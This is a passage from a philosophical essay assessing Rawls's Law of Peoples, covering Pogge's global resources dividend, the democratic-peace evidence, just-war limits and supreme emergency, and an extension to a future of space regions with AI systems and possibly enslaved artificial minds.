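Rawls recognised that an egalitarian principle, like the duty of assistance, might have a target and a cutoff. It could help the world's poor until their basic needs were met and their society could stand on its own. In that case, he wrote, the principle and the duty "could be much the same", differing mainly on practical questions of taxation and administration. Pogge had told Rawls that his own current view had a cutoff.

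Pogge's essay on the dividend largely supports this. He wants everyone to be able to meet their basic needs with dignity, and he expects a smaller charge might be enough once severe poverty has ended. Beitz's global difference principle has no such stopping point, so Rawls's disagreement with it remains.

Pogge's target still differs from Rawls's because it concerns persons rather than institutions. A decent people might have fair courts and a working system of consultation, while farm labourers in one remote province have enough to eat but cannot read and depend entirely on their landlords. Rawls might consider the duty of assistance fulfilled in this case, but Pogge would not, because he wants the poor to be literate, free from personal dependence and able to defend their interests against compatriots as well as foreigners. On Freeman's reading of basic needs, however, Rawls should agree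 with Pogge, because illiterate labourers cannot take advantage of their society's rights and opportunities.

The administrative differences between assistance and Pogge's dividend matter more than Rawls suggests. Donors of assistance largely decide whom to help and on what conditions, whereas poor societies receive the dividend under general rules, without having to do political favours for a donor or adopt its preferred institutions. A burdened society that received the same amount under either scheme would have considerably more independence under Pogge's.

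## Whether peace between liberal and decent peoples would last

Rawls would let well-ordered peoples become as unequal in wealth as their choices make them, and wealthier peoples tend to have stronger militaries. A country that kept its treaties while it was weak may find fifty years later that it could gain by breaking them. A world of liberal and decent peoples would not be a realistic utopia if its members would go to war once they could gain by breaking their treaties.

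### Two reasons for keeping an agreement

Suppose Kazanistan and a liberal neighbour agree to keep their armies fifty kilometres from their common border. If each complies only because the other could retaliate, the agreement is a modus vivendi. Rawls wanted stability for the right reasons, in which peoples keep to the Law of Peoples partly because they accept it as fair, though he expected them to benefit from it too.

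While two neighbouring peoples have equally strong armies, an outsider cannot tell whether they keep the peace on principle or only because neither expects to win a war. The difference would show if a flood or a mutiny forced one of them to leave its border unguarded.

Rawls thought peoples could acquire this allegiance through a process he called moral learning. It begins when peoples see each other comply with the rules. For example, inspectors find no troops near the border year after year, and each government concludes that the other means to keep its word. The two come to trust each other and see that the rules benefit them and the people they care about. Eventually they accept the rules as an ideal of conduct. If an officer then proposed seizing the unguarded border, his colleagues would be shocked, even though thirty years earlier they would have considered the chances of success.

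Rawls compares this process to the gradual and at first reluctant acceptance of religious toleration, which began as a truce between Catholics and Protestants. The comparison is encouraging, but within each country a government could enforce the truce while attitudes changed. Rawls rejects a world government, so peoples would have to learn without one. European states did largely stop fighting one another over religion after 1648, with no common government above them, but they continued to go to war for other reasons.

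Rawls admits that his account of stability is a conjecture that history has to confirm. The society of liberal peoples must prove stable as some members become more successful than others. But he defines success as justice, freedom, civic culture and decent economic well-being, and expressly leaves out military prowess, so this test does not cover shifts in military strength, which a sceptic would most want to know about.

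### Peace by satisfaction

Rawls takes his idea of lasting peace from the French political thinker Raymond Aron, who distinguished three kinds of peace. Peace by power depends on a balance of strength or on one side's dominance, and peace by impotence depends on each side's ability to destroy the other. In "peace by satisfaction", countries do not want more territory or subjects, do not try to spread their institutions, and take no pleasure in ruling others.

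Rawls argues that liberal peoples meet these conditions because of how they govern themselves. In *Are Liberal Peoples Peaceful?*, Wenar and Milanovic (2008) find three reasons for this claim in his text and doubt all of them.

The first is commerce. Following Montesquieu, Rawls thinks that trade makes people gentler and that a trading people can buy what it lacks. But trading countries have also used force to open markets, as the United States did when Commodore Perry ended Japan's isolation. The British writer Norman Angell argued in 1909 that war between the European powers had become unprofitable, and he may well have been right, but they still went to war in 1914.

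Second, Rawls thinks that a people with just institutions need not want to become richer. Wenar and Milanovic reply that every liberal people they know of has made greater wealth a goal of national policy. They add that this reason conflicts with the first, since people trade to become richer.

Finally, a liberal people has no state religion to impose on others, but it might try to impose liberalism. Many Americans have wanted to spread democracy abroad, sometimes by force. This objection matters most for Kazanistan, which would be an obvious target. Rawls would answer that liberals who understand toleration will leave Kazanistan alone. Even if he is right, Kazanistan's safety would depend on liberal voters accepting a disputed philosophical argument, and Rawls did not expect all of them to do so.

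Aron also held that peace by satisfaction lasts only if it includes every state. Rawls agrees that one strong state bent on expansion is enough to make all the others rearm. Even satisfied peoples will therefore need armies as long as such a state exists or might appear, and their neighbours will have to judge what those armies are for.

### The record between democracies

Rawls's main evidence is that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800. He goes through the famous wars to show that none is an exception, because Athens and the American South kept slaves and Germany under Bismarck never had a properly constitutional government. Scholars call this pattern the democratic peace. The reference entry *Democratic peace* (2015) gives the usual version of the thesis, that war is less likely between two democracies than between a democracy and a nondemocracy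 or two nondemocracies.

Researchers often test the thesis by counting each pair of countries in each year as one observation. In 1993 the political scientists Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett examined more than 29,000 observations from 1946 to 1986, including only pairs of neighbours and pairs that included a major power. They found 32 wars, none between two democracies.

Something other than democracy, such as wealth or an alliance, might explain this pattern. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to account for the whole pattern. If 1 per cent of the other pairs had it, 47 per cent of the democratic pairs would need to have it, and a factor found in 3 per cent of the other pairs could not account for the whole pattern. By this standard,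 the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

This is a strong result, but it does not answer the challenge in *Triangulating War* (2018), which is that a country's conflicts depend on one another. A country has little reason to attack another that is already fighting its enemy. If democracies tend to quarrel with the same autocracies, they will seldom fight each other, regardless of how they view each other's political systems. *Triangulating War* accounted for these connections by treating conflicts as a network. The democratic peace then disappeared, and pairs of democracies even seemed more prone to conflict than mixed pairs. The finding held across several measures of democracy and conflict.

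The network study casts doubt on whether democracy caused the peace between democracies, and the cause is what matters to Rawls. If democracies have kept the peace because they had the same enemies, their peace is a modus vivendi and may end when they no longer share those enemies. The study does not reveal overlooked wars between democracies, since it covers militarised disputes, which include threats and clashes well short of war.

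Piras (2015), in *A Refutation of Democratic Peace Assumptions in Liberal Projects for Global Order*, complains that Rawls treats the democratic peace as a fixed feature of the world and oversimplifies the work of Michael Doyle, the political scientist on whom he relied most. This is a little unfair, since Rawls quotes Doyle's warning against calling wars between liberal states impossible and concedes that the democratic peace sometimes fails.

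### Democracies that attack others

The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Most studies of the democratic peace don't count these operations against it because they define a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Rawls blames the operations on "monopolistic and oligarchic interests" that acted without the public's knowledge.

He generalises this explanation into a hypothesis. Democracies become more peaceful as they come closer to having five things:

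- fair equality of opportunity, especially in education
- a decent distribution of income and wealth
- government as the employer of last resort, or policies with the same effect
- basic health care for everyone
- publicly financed elections and reliable public information about policy

Where a democracy behaves aggressively, Rawls expects to find that some of these are missing.

Colonial wars are hard for Rawls to explain. Wenar and Milanovic cite political scientist Sebastian Rosato's count of 108 wars that states fought between 1815 and 1975 against opponents outside the system of states. The few liberal democracies of the period took part in 66 of them, half against peoples who had until then been independent and half against existing colonies. Wenar and Milanovic argue that if Rawls replied that Britain and France were not liberal enough at the time, he would have to give up the evidence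 of peace between democracies from the same years.

That reply is too quick because some of the studies Rawls relied on set a low standard for democracy. They required only regular contested elections, a parliament at least as powerful as the executive, and participation by 10 per cent of adults. If such flawed democracies stayed at peace with one another, better ones might stay at peace with everybody. Rawls's hypothesis is consistent with the historical record, but it has hardly been tested, because few countries have ever come close to having all five features.

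Wenar and Milanovic also offer a different explanation of democratic aggression. When a policy affects a country where many citizens trade, study or have relatives, many groups take an interest and restrain one another. When it affects a distant country that few citizens know, a mining company or an arms maker may be the only group that cares, and it can capture the policy without corruption because other citizens are indifferent. Wenar and Milanovic conclude that peace between two democracies will be secure to the extent that the two trade, share historical experience and have many cross-border contacts.

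Public financing of elections might reduce a mining company's influence, but it would not give voters a reason to learn about a country they never think about.

### From democracies to decent peoples

Everything so far concerns democracies, and Kazanistan is not one. Rawls says it will not start a war because a decent people, by definition, has no aggressive aims. But if Kazanistan invaded a neighbour, it would then count as an outlaw state, and it would still be true that no decent people had ever started a war. The definition therefore does little to reassure the neighbour, which needs to know whether a country that is decent today will still be decent in twenty years.

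Rawls gives one reason the peace might last: Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim society, interprets jihad spiritually. That interpretation could strongly restrain rulers who believe in it. But theologians can change their minds, and a ruler who wants a war can promote the ones who agree with him.

Wenar and Milanovic mention several explanations from the literature for why democracies keep the peace with one another. The table adds how each would apply to Kazanistan.

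| Explanation of peace between democracies | Would it apply to Kazanistan? |
|---|---|
| Public deliberation slows leaders down | Partly, since the rulers must consult every group, though they make the decision |
| Open debate prevents surprise attacks and shows opponents how determined a country is | Only if the assemblies discuss war in public |
| Leaders who waste resources on wars may lose office | Hardly, since voters cannot remove the rulers |
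| Liberal governments trust others that answer to their voters | No |
| Trade and contacts give many people a stake in peace | Yes, if Kazanistan has them |

Kazanistan therefore has some of the restraints but lacks the threat of losing an election, which is probably the one that leaders notice most.

In *One World, Many Peoples* (2006), Doyle denies that the democratic peace supports respect for decent hierarchical peoples. He argues that liberals respect other liberal governments because these represent individuals, and for the same reason are suspicious of governments that avoid accountability to the majority. He asks why anyone should trust rulers who "will not trust their own publics". Ordinary citizens may share this suspicion. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports that people in Brazil and Germany, in samples of about 3,000 each, were less willing to support attacking a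 foreign country when it was described as a democracy.

Doyle's argument seems better suited to an absolute monarch than to Kazanistan, whose rulers have to explain themselves to every group, though they still do not trust the public with the final decision. His historical finding that liberal states are as war-prone as any others in their relations with nonliberal ones does not depend on that argument. Some researchers disagree with the finding, but Wenar and Milanovic judge the evidence that democracies are peaceful towards nondemocracies to be much weaker than the evidence that they are peaceful towards each other. The weaker evidence is also hard to interpret, because the data often do not show which side started a war and do not separate out wars meant to stop atrocities.

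So decent peoples may have more to fear from liberal ones than the reverse. This danger adds to the case for equal standing, because voters are more likely to think about a neighbour that trades with their country and sits on the same international bodies.

There is almost no evidence about peace among decent peoples because there are so few candidates to study. Wenar and Milanovic know of no theorist who has predicted it from them. In Maoz and Russett's data, where each observation is one pair of states in one year, war broke out in roughly one observation in a thousand. Förster's three candidates, Qatar, Singapore and Oman, form three pairs, which would yield 120 observations in forty years. At the average rate, there would probably be no war among them even if decency had no effect.

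The evidence therefore gives no reason to expect decent peoples to be aggressive, but it also doesn't support Rawls's confidence that peace with them would last. It supports trading and building contacts with them over keeping them at a distance.

### When the balance of power shifts

Realists hold that international relations have remained a struggle for wealth and power since the time of Thucydides. They think an agreement between countries reflects their relative strength at the time, and that the countries will revise or break it when their relative strength changes. Rawls replies that people can reform their institutions, and that these reforms change what a country wants. On his account, a liberal people that grows stronger than its neighbour still has no use for the neighbour's land.

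Realists can accept that democracies have not fought one another and still reject Rawls's explanation. Wenar and Milanovic report the realists' argument that there were few democracies before the Second World War, and that many of these were in no position to fight each other. On the realist account, the United States was afterwards strong enough to impose peace in western Europe and the Americas, and did so for its own economic and security reasons. If this is right, the peace should weaken as American dominance does. One difficulty for the realists is that the Soviet Union dominated eastern Europe just as thoroughly, yet it used force in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

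The best historical test would be a case in which one democracy overtook another. The United States overtook Britain, first in wealth and later in naval power, and the two did not fight. Rawls could fairly cite this as an example of the peace he had in mind. Realists would point out that Britain was worried about Germany at the time. The two countries also shared a language and traded heavily, which may not be true of Kazanistan and its neighbour.

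A shift in power is more dangerous where one side doubts the other's future intentions. Suppose Kazanistan discovers oil and doubles its army. Its liberal neighbour may believe the present rulers are peaceful and still worry about their successors, whom no election can remove. It might consider attacking while it still can, and if Kazanistan guessed this, it would have a reason to arm faster. Wenar and Milanovic note this danger, which can arise even if both governments want peace.

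Rawls's answer has to be moral learning, in which each side becomes less fearful after long experience of the other's compliance. But an arms race can develop in a few years, well before the decades it takes to build trust. Inspections, advance notice of military exercises and limits on certain weapons would help in the meantime. These measures belong to a modus vivendi, an arrangement each side keeps out of self-interest. Rawls has no reason to reject them, because he thinks peoples develop allegiance to shared rules by seeing others comply with them.

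Economic inequality could also undermine the peace. Wenar and Milanovic imagine the United States becoming as poor relative to China as China was relative to the United States in 2008. They suspect that injured self-respect could then help push Americans towards aggression. Even if Rawls is right that a poorer people has no good reason to feel inferior, people also act on bad reasons. Limiting inequality might therefore be worthwhile for the sake of peace, even if justice does not require it.

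### Defence against an aggressive outlaw state

Peace by satisfaction has to be general, so Rawls must explain what to do about a state that refuses to join. Liberal and decent peoples may fight in self-defence and help defend their allies. A benevolent absolutism may do the same, because any society that is not aggressive and honours human rights may resist invasion. A liberal government may conscript its citizens to protect liberty, but not to obtain oil or increase its influence.

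Well-ordered peoples may go to war before troops cross their border if they "sincerely and reasonably believe" that an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger their security. They may also resist a state that tries to force intolerable terms on them. Rawls's example is the demand Germany presumably intended to make of France before the First World War.

This standard is reasonable, but governments can abuse it. Wenar and Milanovic cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American and British governments justified largely on grounds of security. Citizens cannot check secret intelligence, so they have to trust much of what their government tells them. Bad campaign finance laws are a poor explanation for the invasion, because Britain took part and its laws were much closer to Rawls's ideal than America's. Rawls wanted well-ordered peoples to have a common forum for their policy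 towards outlaw states. He did not say that they need its approval before going to war, but requiring a government to show its evidence to other peoples, at least when no attack is imminent, would make "reasonably" a stricter requirement.

The aim of a war must be a just and lasting peace, especially with the present enemy. Rawls holds the outlaw state's leaders and the elites who assist them responsible for the war, but not its civilians or most of its soldiers. Soldiers may be attacked only because a people has no other way to defend itself. A people may not go beyond these limits to end the war sooner.

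Rawls allows one exception to the ban on attacking civilians, which he calls a supreme emergency, following the political theorist Michael Walzer. He thinks Britain could arguably justify bombing German cities when it stood alone after the fall of France in June 1940, and perhaps until the German defeat at Stalingrad in February 1943. A Nazi victory would have threatened civilised life everywhere, and Britain had no other means of breaking Germany's superior power. Even then, the bombing had to promise some substantial good. The emergency was over by the time of the attack on Dresden in February 1945. Catholic doctrine rejects the exception because it forbids deliberately killing the innocent, whatever the consequences.

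The exception is narrow. If an outlaw state invaded one of Kazanistan's provinces for its oil, losing the war would be a disaster for the people who lived there, but it would not threaten civilised life everywhere. Kazanistan would therefore have to accept defeat rather than bomb the enemy's cities.

Roberts, in *War and Peace in The Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls's account of force is closer to Kant's hope for a peaceful federation than to Walzer's theory of just war. Rawls did not think he departed significantly from Walzer, but Roberts's reading fits what Rawls says about how a war should end. The victors may restrict the defeated country's foreign policy for a time, but they must let it have a well-ordered government of its own, and during the fighting they should show its people what kind of peace to expect.

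## Applying the model to a future divided among regions with different values

Rawls's account of war and peace concerns human societies on one planet, whose relative strength usually changes over decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) imagine a future in which AI systems become far better than people at science, engineering and planning, and groups with different values use them to settle other planets and eventually other stars. Each group would govern its own region. The regions would share a few rules, such as a ban on attacking one another, but would have no common government.

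Rawls found it natural to picture the future world as largely a set of federations of peoples, like the European Community, with some institutions that could speak for all of them, like the United Nations. Regions in space might want something similar.

### Existing ideas about a divided future

A related question is whose values AI systems should follow when people disagree deeply about morality. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different beliefs, rather than try to identify the true morality and build it into machines. His argument is close to Rawls's reason for not resting political principles on a single philosophy of life. But Gabriel wants shared principles for AI, whereas regions in a divided future might each give their AI systems different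 values.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers how people with different moral views might share the resources of space. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

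Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that better reasoning would bring everyone to agree and so make such bargains unnecessary. Differences in values could instead grow as people reason further, much as two people who walk from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People in the future might also alter their natures and rely on AI advisers with different training, which could widen the differences.

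In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) starts from the liberal tradition of tolerance. He imagines a law-abiding group of people who spend all their spare money on making paperclips. (In a standard example of a dangerous AI system, the system turns everything it can reach into paperclips.) A liberal might find the hobby pointless but would have no reason to stop it. Carlsmith would show similar restraint towards aliens or AI systems with strange values, as long as they were peaceful.

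*Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to how present decisions affect the far future, underestimate the ordinary liberal combination of free markets and democratic governments that correct market failures. This combination would be harder to maintain between regions, which have no common democracy. Rawls thought that trade between peoples stays fair only if fair background conditions last from one generation to the next. He also assumed that the largest economies would not try to monopolise the market, but a region whose AI was a year ahead of everyone else's might well try.

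None of these works was written to apply the Law of Peoples to such a future, so the analysis below is an inference from Rawls's text.

### Whether Rawls's assumptions would still hold

Rawls trusts peoples to keep fair agreements because of their institutions, which in a liberal society include a government that answers to its citizens. Today, a government that ignores its citizens also risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutinies. If AI systems did the work and operated the weapons, a small group could rule a region without anyone else's cooperation. The region's conduct abroad would then depend on that group's character, and Rawls gives no reason to trust such a group.

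Technology might replace some of this trust. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. For example, two regions might fit their warships with controls that disable them at an agreed border. The regions could agree to this without thinking the border fair, so their motives would be those of a modus vivendi. But the agreement could survive a shift in the balance of power, which Rawls thought a modus vivendi could not do. Someone would still have to maintain the controls, and a body that did so for every region would have much of the power of the world government Rawls rejected.

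The representatives in Rawls's agreement do not know how strong their peoples are, but real regions would. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, the result of a bargain depends heavily on the parties' power and on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose three regions have to divide ninety uninhabited star systems, and the strongest could easily seize seventy of them. In an open negotiation, it would refuse fewer than seventy. Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody would propose a division by strength, because nobody would know who would gain from it. The veil shows that such a division is unfair, but it gives the strongest region no motive to accept less.

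It is also unclear what the representatives would propose instead. The eight principles contain no rule about who may settle empty territory. Rawls's argument that someone must be responsible for land is a reason for each star system to have an owner, but it does not determine who that should be. Carlsmith compares competition for distant galaxies to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, which is very different from an invasion. If the paperclip-makers won most of the reachable universe through honest work and trade, he would regard it as a catastrophic waste, but not as wrong in the same way as killing people and taking their property. Under Rawls's rules it would not be wrong at all, since Rawls does not consider inequality between peoples unjust in itself.

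Rawls is more helpful on population. He says that a people may not make up for failing to regulate its numbers by conquering its neighbours or by migrating into their territory without their consent. This rule would matter a great deal if a region could double its population overnight by copying artificial minds, because the copies would give it no claim to anyone else's land. For empty territory, the representatives might add a rule that gives each region an equal share, or a share proportional to its population on a fixed date.

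A real agreement would be most like Rawls's if the regions made it early, before anyone knew which would be strongest. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another advantage of bargaining early. Many people can now satisfy most of their wants with modest resources, but once they are extremely rich, they may be left with wants that no amount of resources can fully satisfy.

Rawls describes human rights as necessary conditions of social cooperation. If machines produced everything, people would no longer need to cooperate to produce food or housing. They would still live under common laws, and Rawls could base their rights on that. But if cooperation meant contributing to production, the argument would support rights for the machines better than for the people. Refusing to trade is one of the main ways Rawls's peoples put pressure on governments that violate human rights, but it would have little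 effect on a region that could make everything it needed.

Distance could also make it harder for regions to form close ties. Rawls expects peoples to learn to trust one another through long experience, but he thinks that affinity, or the sense of closeness between them, weakens as common institutions cover a larger area and cultural distances increase. Statesmen have to work against this tendency. He thinks peoples who cooperate for long enough may come to care about each other and even make sacrifices for each other. Earth and Mars could perhaps do this, since a message takes at most about twenty-two minutes to travel between them, but regions ten light-years apart would wait twenty years for the answer to a question.

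Rawls adds in a footnote that this psychology limits what the Law of Peoples can sensibly include. Very distant regions might keep a rule against attacking each other, though attacks would be difficult anyway, but they would probably not keep a duty to assist each other's poor.

### Three regions in one star system

Suppose three regions are close enough to trade. Arden is a liberal democracy. Kazanistan is still the decent hierarchical people Rawls imagined, and reserves its highest offices for Muslims. Tarn has two million human citizens, who vote, worship as they like and criticise their government freely. It attacks nobody and keeps its treaties. But two hundred million artificial minds do all its work. They own nothing and may not leave, and their owners can alter or delete them.

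If neither Arden nor Kazanistan uses machines that might be persons, they can treat each other much as they would on Earth. If they mine the same asteroids, Kazanistan should have an equal say in the quotas, for the same reasons it should have an equal say in a shared fishery. Arden may still officially say that a Christian like Miriam should be able to become a judge.

Tarn is a much harder case. Rawls requires a decent society to secure human rights for "all members of the people". If the artificial minds are tools, Tarn meets this requirement and is in fact a liberal people. If they are members, Tarn is a slave society. Rawls stresses that slavery in the American South violated the rights of nearly half the population, and in Tarn it would violate the rights of 99 per cent.

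| What Tarn's artificial minds are | How Tarn would count | What Arden and Kazanistan could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that feel nothing and have no aims of their own | A liberal people | Treat it as an equal |
| Beings that can suffer but cannot understand justice | A liberal people that may be practising cruelty | Criticise it, and propose a new rule, since Rawls's list does not cover such beings |
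| Persons | An outlaw state | Expose it, refuse its trade and, in grave cases, intervene |

The case of Qatar's foreign workers raised a similar question about membership, but nobody doubts that they are persons, and they are citizens of other countries. The artificial minds in Tarn have no other country, and Tarn's government denies that they are the kind of beings that could belong to one.

### Who counts as a member

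Before we can call Tarn a slave society, we need to know whether its artificial minds could take part in social cooperation. Rawls says that a slave economy runs on commands and lacks the idea of social cooperation. But a farmer also commands an ox, and this does not make the farm a slave society, because an ox could not take part in social cooperation on any terms.

In Rawls's domestic theory, citizens have two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise a conception of the good. These powers could serve as a test of personhood. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that neither power requires sentience, which they define as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both powers, and it would then be a person with claims of its own.

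Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that present AI systems have these powers or that future ones will develop them spontaneously. Designers would probably have to build them in deliberately. The powers would also have to last, since Rawls thinks of a person as exercising them over a complete life. A program that ran for a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. However, an artificial person would need only roughly ordinary human ability in the relevant respects.

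If this is right, outsiders would look for a lasting sense of justice in Tarn's machines, and for aims the machines had formed for themselves. Tarn's government could not defend itself by saying that nobody has proved the machines are conscious. A machine might, for example, refuse its owner's order to cheat a customer and explain why the order was unfair. One refusal would be weak evidence, since a designer could program it, but a consistent record in unfamiliar cases would be stronger.

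This test is difficult to use between regions because it comes from a liberal view of citizens that Rawls does not ask decent peoples to accept. He asks them to regard their members as responsible, able to recognise their duties, and capable of moral learning. An artificial mind might fit this description without having formed its own plan of life. The threshold for urgent human rights could therefore be lower than that for liberal citizenship. Arden and Kazanistan might then agree that Tarn's minds should not be slaves but disagree about whether they should be citizens.

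Some people in Kazanistan might answer that only beings with souls have rights. Rawls would not let their government defend Tarn with this argument, since peoples owe one another reasons they can all share. For the same reason, Arden could not condemn Tarn by appealing to a theory of consciousness that other regions reasonably doubted. Rawls did not base human rights on any doctrine about human nature, so his argument allows for members who are not human.

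Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four responses to artificial persons. We could add sentience to Rawls's conception of the person, abandon the conception, give artificial persons the same rights as human ones, or accept them as persons and rethink what the two kinds owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last, because artificial persons would differ from us in their identity over time, what they need to continue existing, and their reasons for cooperating.

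Identical rights could cause trouble in Tarn. If every artificial mind had a vote, artificial minds would make up 99 per cent of the electorate, and a party could win an election by copying its supporters. But Tarn could free the minds from slavery without giving them equal votes. It could let them own property and leave, and consult them through bodies that represented them as groups. Tarn would then be decent but not liberal, and copying a mind would not give that mind more influence. Arden might think this unjust to the artificial minds, as Rawls's arrangement is unjust to Miriam, but it would be much better than servitude.

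Rawls's list of rights would also need some interpretation. For an artificial mind, the right to life would presumably include protection from deletion and enough electricity and computing power to keep running. Liberty of conscience would have to prohibit owners from editing its beliefs. Formal equality is harder to interpret if a mind copies itself after signing a contract, because both copies remember signing it.

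### Servants who do not complain

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy kinds of servitude that might still be bad. If Tarn designed its artificial minds this way, none would accept an offer of free passage out from Arden's inspectors, and none would object if consulted.

Their contentment would not show that Tarn had treated them fairly, because Tarn chose what would make them content. Human rulers can indoctrinate people, but some people resist, and their children may think differently. A designer might be able to make resistance impossible.

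This is a problem for the test of the two moral powers. One of those powers includes the ability to revise one's conception of the good, so if Tarn's minds could never question their wish to serve, they would not count as persons. Tarn could then escape the charge of slavery by making its servants less able to object to it. The lower threshold for decent peoples would help, since minds that understood their duties might still qualify, but Tarn could respond by removing that ability too.

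Building a machine without the two moral powers that make someone a person can be harmless, as it is with a calculator. But disabling one of those powers in a mind that already had both would be a serious wrong, like drugging a prisoner into obedience. The hardest case is the intermediate one, in which a company knows how to build persons and deliberately stops just short. An agreement between regions could more easily forbid disabling a power in an existing mind than require anyone to create persons.

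Sentience also matters, even if personhood does not depend on it. Rawls's list would not cover minds that could suffer but not reason about justice. Carlsmith compares the treatment of digital minds to that of children, whom parents may not abuse even in their own homes. A rule against cruelty to any being that can suffer would fill this gap, although the regions would still disagree about which beings can suffer.

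Arden could also try to pay Tarn to treat its artificial minds better. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a minority that cares about digital welfare to achieve a lot this way if the improvements are cheap and others are merely indifferent. But they also discuss threats. If Tarn knew how much Arden cared, it could create new minds and threaten to make them suffer unless Arden paid more. A fixed payment for freeing existing minds, with inspections and a ban on making new servants, would be safer than paying for each improvement.

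Tarn might have started as a group that left Arden because Arden had banned artificial servants. Rawls denied that the American South had a right to secede to keep slavery, and the same reasoning would apply to leaving for another planet. If the servants are persons, the founders could not gain a right to own them by moving beyond the reach of Arden's courts.

### Values that do not stop at a border

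Kazanistan's wish to be a devout Muslim society concerns only its own territory, so one planet may be enough to satisfy it. Other values concern the whole universe. For example, a region that wants as much happiness as possible has the same reason to create it on its neighbour's planets as on its own. Carlsmith calls a wish about what other people do within their own sphere a "meddling preference", and notes that most theories of what makes the world good lead to such preferences.

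Dividing territory works less well for values of this kind. Suppose two regions each want as many of a hundred star systems as possible, because they value each additional system as much as the last. An equal division gives each region fifty. If one region has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for all hundred, fighting would give it sixty on average. If the war would also destroy a fifth of the systems, the average falls to forty-eight. The region then does better by keeping the peace, but its restraint depends on how destructive its weapons are.

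Trade can help when groups have compatible aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that values bliss and another that values wisdom. Together they might create a society whose members have both. But two groups that want everyone to worship, and disagree only about which god, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares about the environment.

Rawls holds that a society may seek wider influence only by peaceful means. The happiness-seeking region could therefore publish arguments, welcome immigrants and show visitors how well its citizens live, but it could not seize its neighbours' planets or bribe their generals.

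Advanced AI would make even peaceful persuasion harder to judge. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility of ideas so potent that merely considering them makes a person very likely to adopt them. If a region broadcast such an idea to Kazanistan and most of the population converted within a week, Kazanistan would hardly have decided its own future, even though no one had used force. The regions would need a rule that allowed argument but prohibited techniques that bypass people's judgment, and they would probably disagree about which techniques those were.

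Rawls also distinguishes political reasons for intervening in another society, which all peoples can share, from moral or religious reasons, which depend on a comprehensive doctrine. He thinks pluralistic societies can have a stable peace only if the political reasons prevail. Arden could therefore oppose slavery in Tarn, because the shared law bans it, but the happiness-seeking region could not attack Kazanistan for using its planets inefficiently.

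Carlsmith sets a similar limit on toleration. He would mostly leave a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers alone, even if its members had little happiness, but he would not tolerate people who wanted to torture others or own suffering slaves. He admits that setting such a limit requires some values that not everyone shares.

Rawls's reason for his rule may not persuade a region with universal values. He argues that stable peace requires the rule, and such a region might care more about saving souls or creating happiness than about peace. It might still accept the rule out of caution. Rawls says that each religious sect might prefer the others not to exist, but that having many sects is each one's best assurance of its own liberty. He quotes James Madison, who thought that the variety of sects in the United States prevented any one from becoming a majority and persecuting the rest. A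 region that might lose a war would have a similarly good reason to accept the rule, but one that could defeat all the others together would not.

A doctrine can also contain its own reasons for restraint. The rulers of Kazanistan believe that God willed the religious differences between peoples, so they have a religious reason to leave other societies alone. A strict utilitarian has no equivalent belief, though she might doubt her own theory or expect a war to do more harm than good. Carlsmith gives other agents' preferences some weight in themselves, so if aliens do not want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them. Someone who accepts this still has a reason for restraint when she becomes strong enough to win.

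Rawls did not claim that his argument would convince everyone. He accepted that peoples may have final ends that set them against one another without compromise, citing the American Civil War as an example. He also thought that some "fundamentalists", religious or secular, would see a world of tolerant peoples as a nightmare. Expansionist societies could accept the Law of Peoples only as a modus vivendi, and he saw no peaceful solution for them except domination by one side or exhaustion. So his model could govern regions that hold their values to be universal only if those regions already had some commitment to fair terms, or if the other regions were strong enough to contain them.

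### Permanent borders and permanent enforcement

Cosmopolitans would worry that dividing the future into regions could make grave wrongs permanent. Rawls could tolerate Kazanistan partly because he expected it to reform. Outside pressure has sometimes helped bring about reform. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so their beliefs as well as their conduct seem to have changed after the pressure.

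A self-sufficient region several light-years away might never face such pressure. Its rulers might also face little pressure at home if obedient machines did the work and policed the population. A rule that keeps Miriam from becoming a judge might then last for thousands of years. Tarn could go on making servants until the victims outnumbered everyone who had ever lived on Earth. Anyone who thinks individuals are what ultimately matters will find it hard to accept this for the sake of a border their ancestors agreed on.

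The opposite danger is that one region, or a common government, would impose its values on everyone. A body powerful enough to free Tarn's minds could also force Kazanistan to become secular, or Arden to become devout. Carlsmith argues that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for coercion, the more we are asking for either violence or everyone having the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a majority could ban things it hardly cares about but that matter enormously to a minority.

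A confident enforcer might also be wrong. If a European king in 1600 had been able to permanently impose his subjects' beliefs everywhere, we might all still live under religious conformity. People today tend to think their values improve on those of the past, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this is unsurprising, since the same history produced both the values and the people who judge by them.

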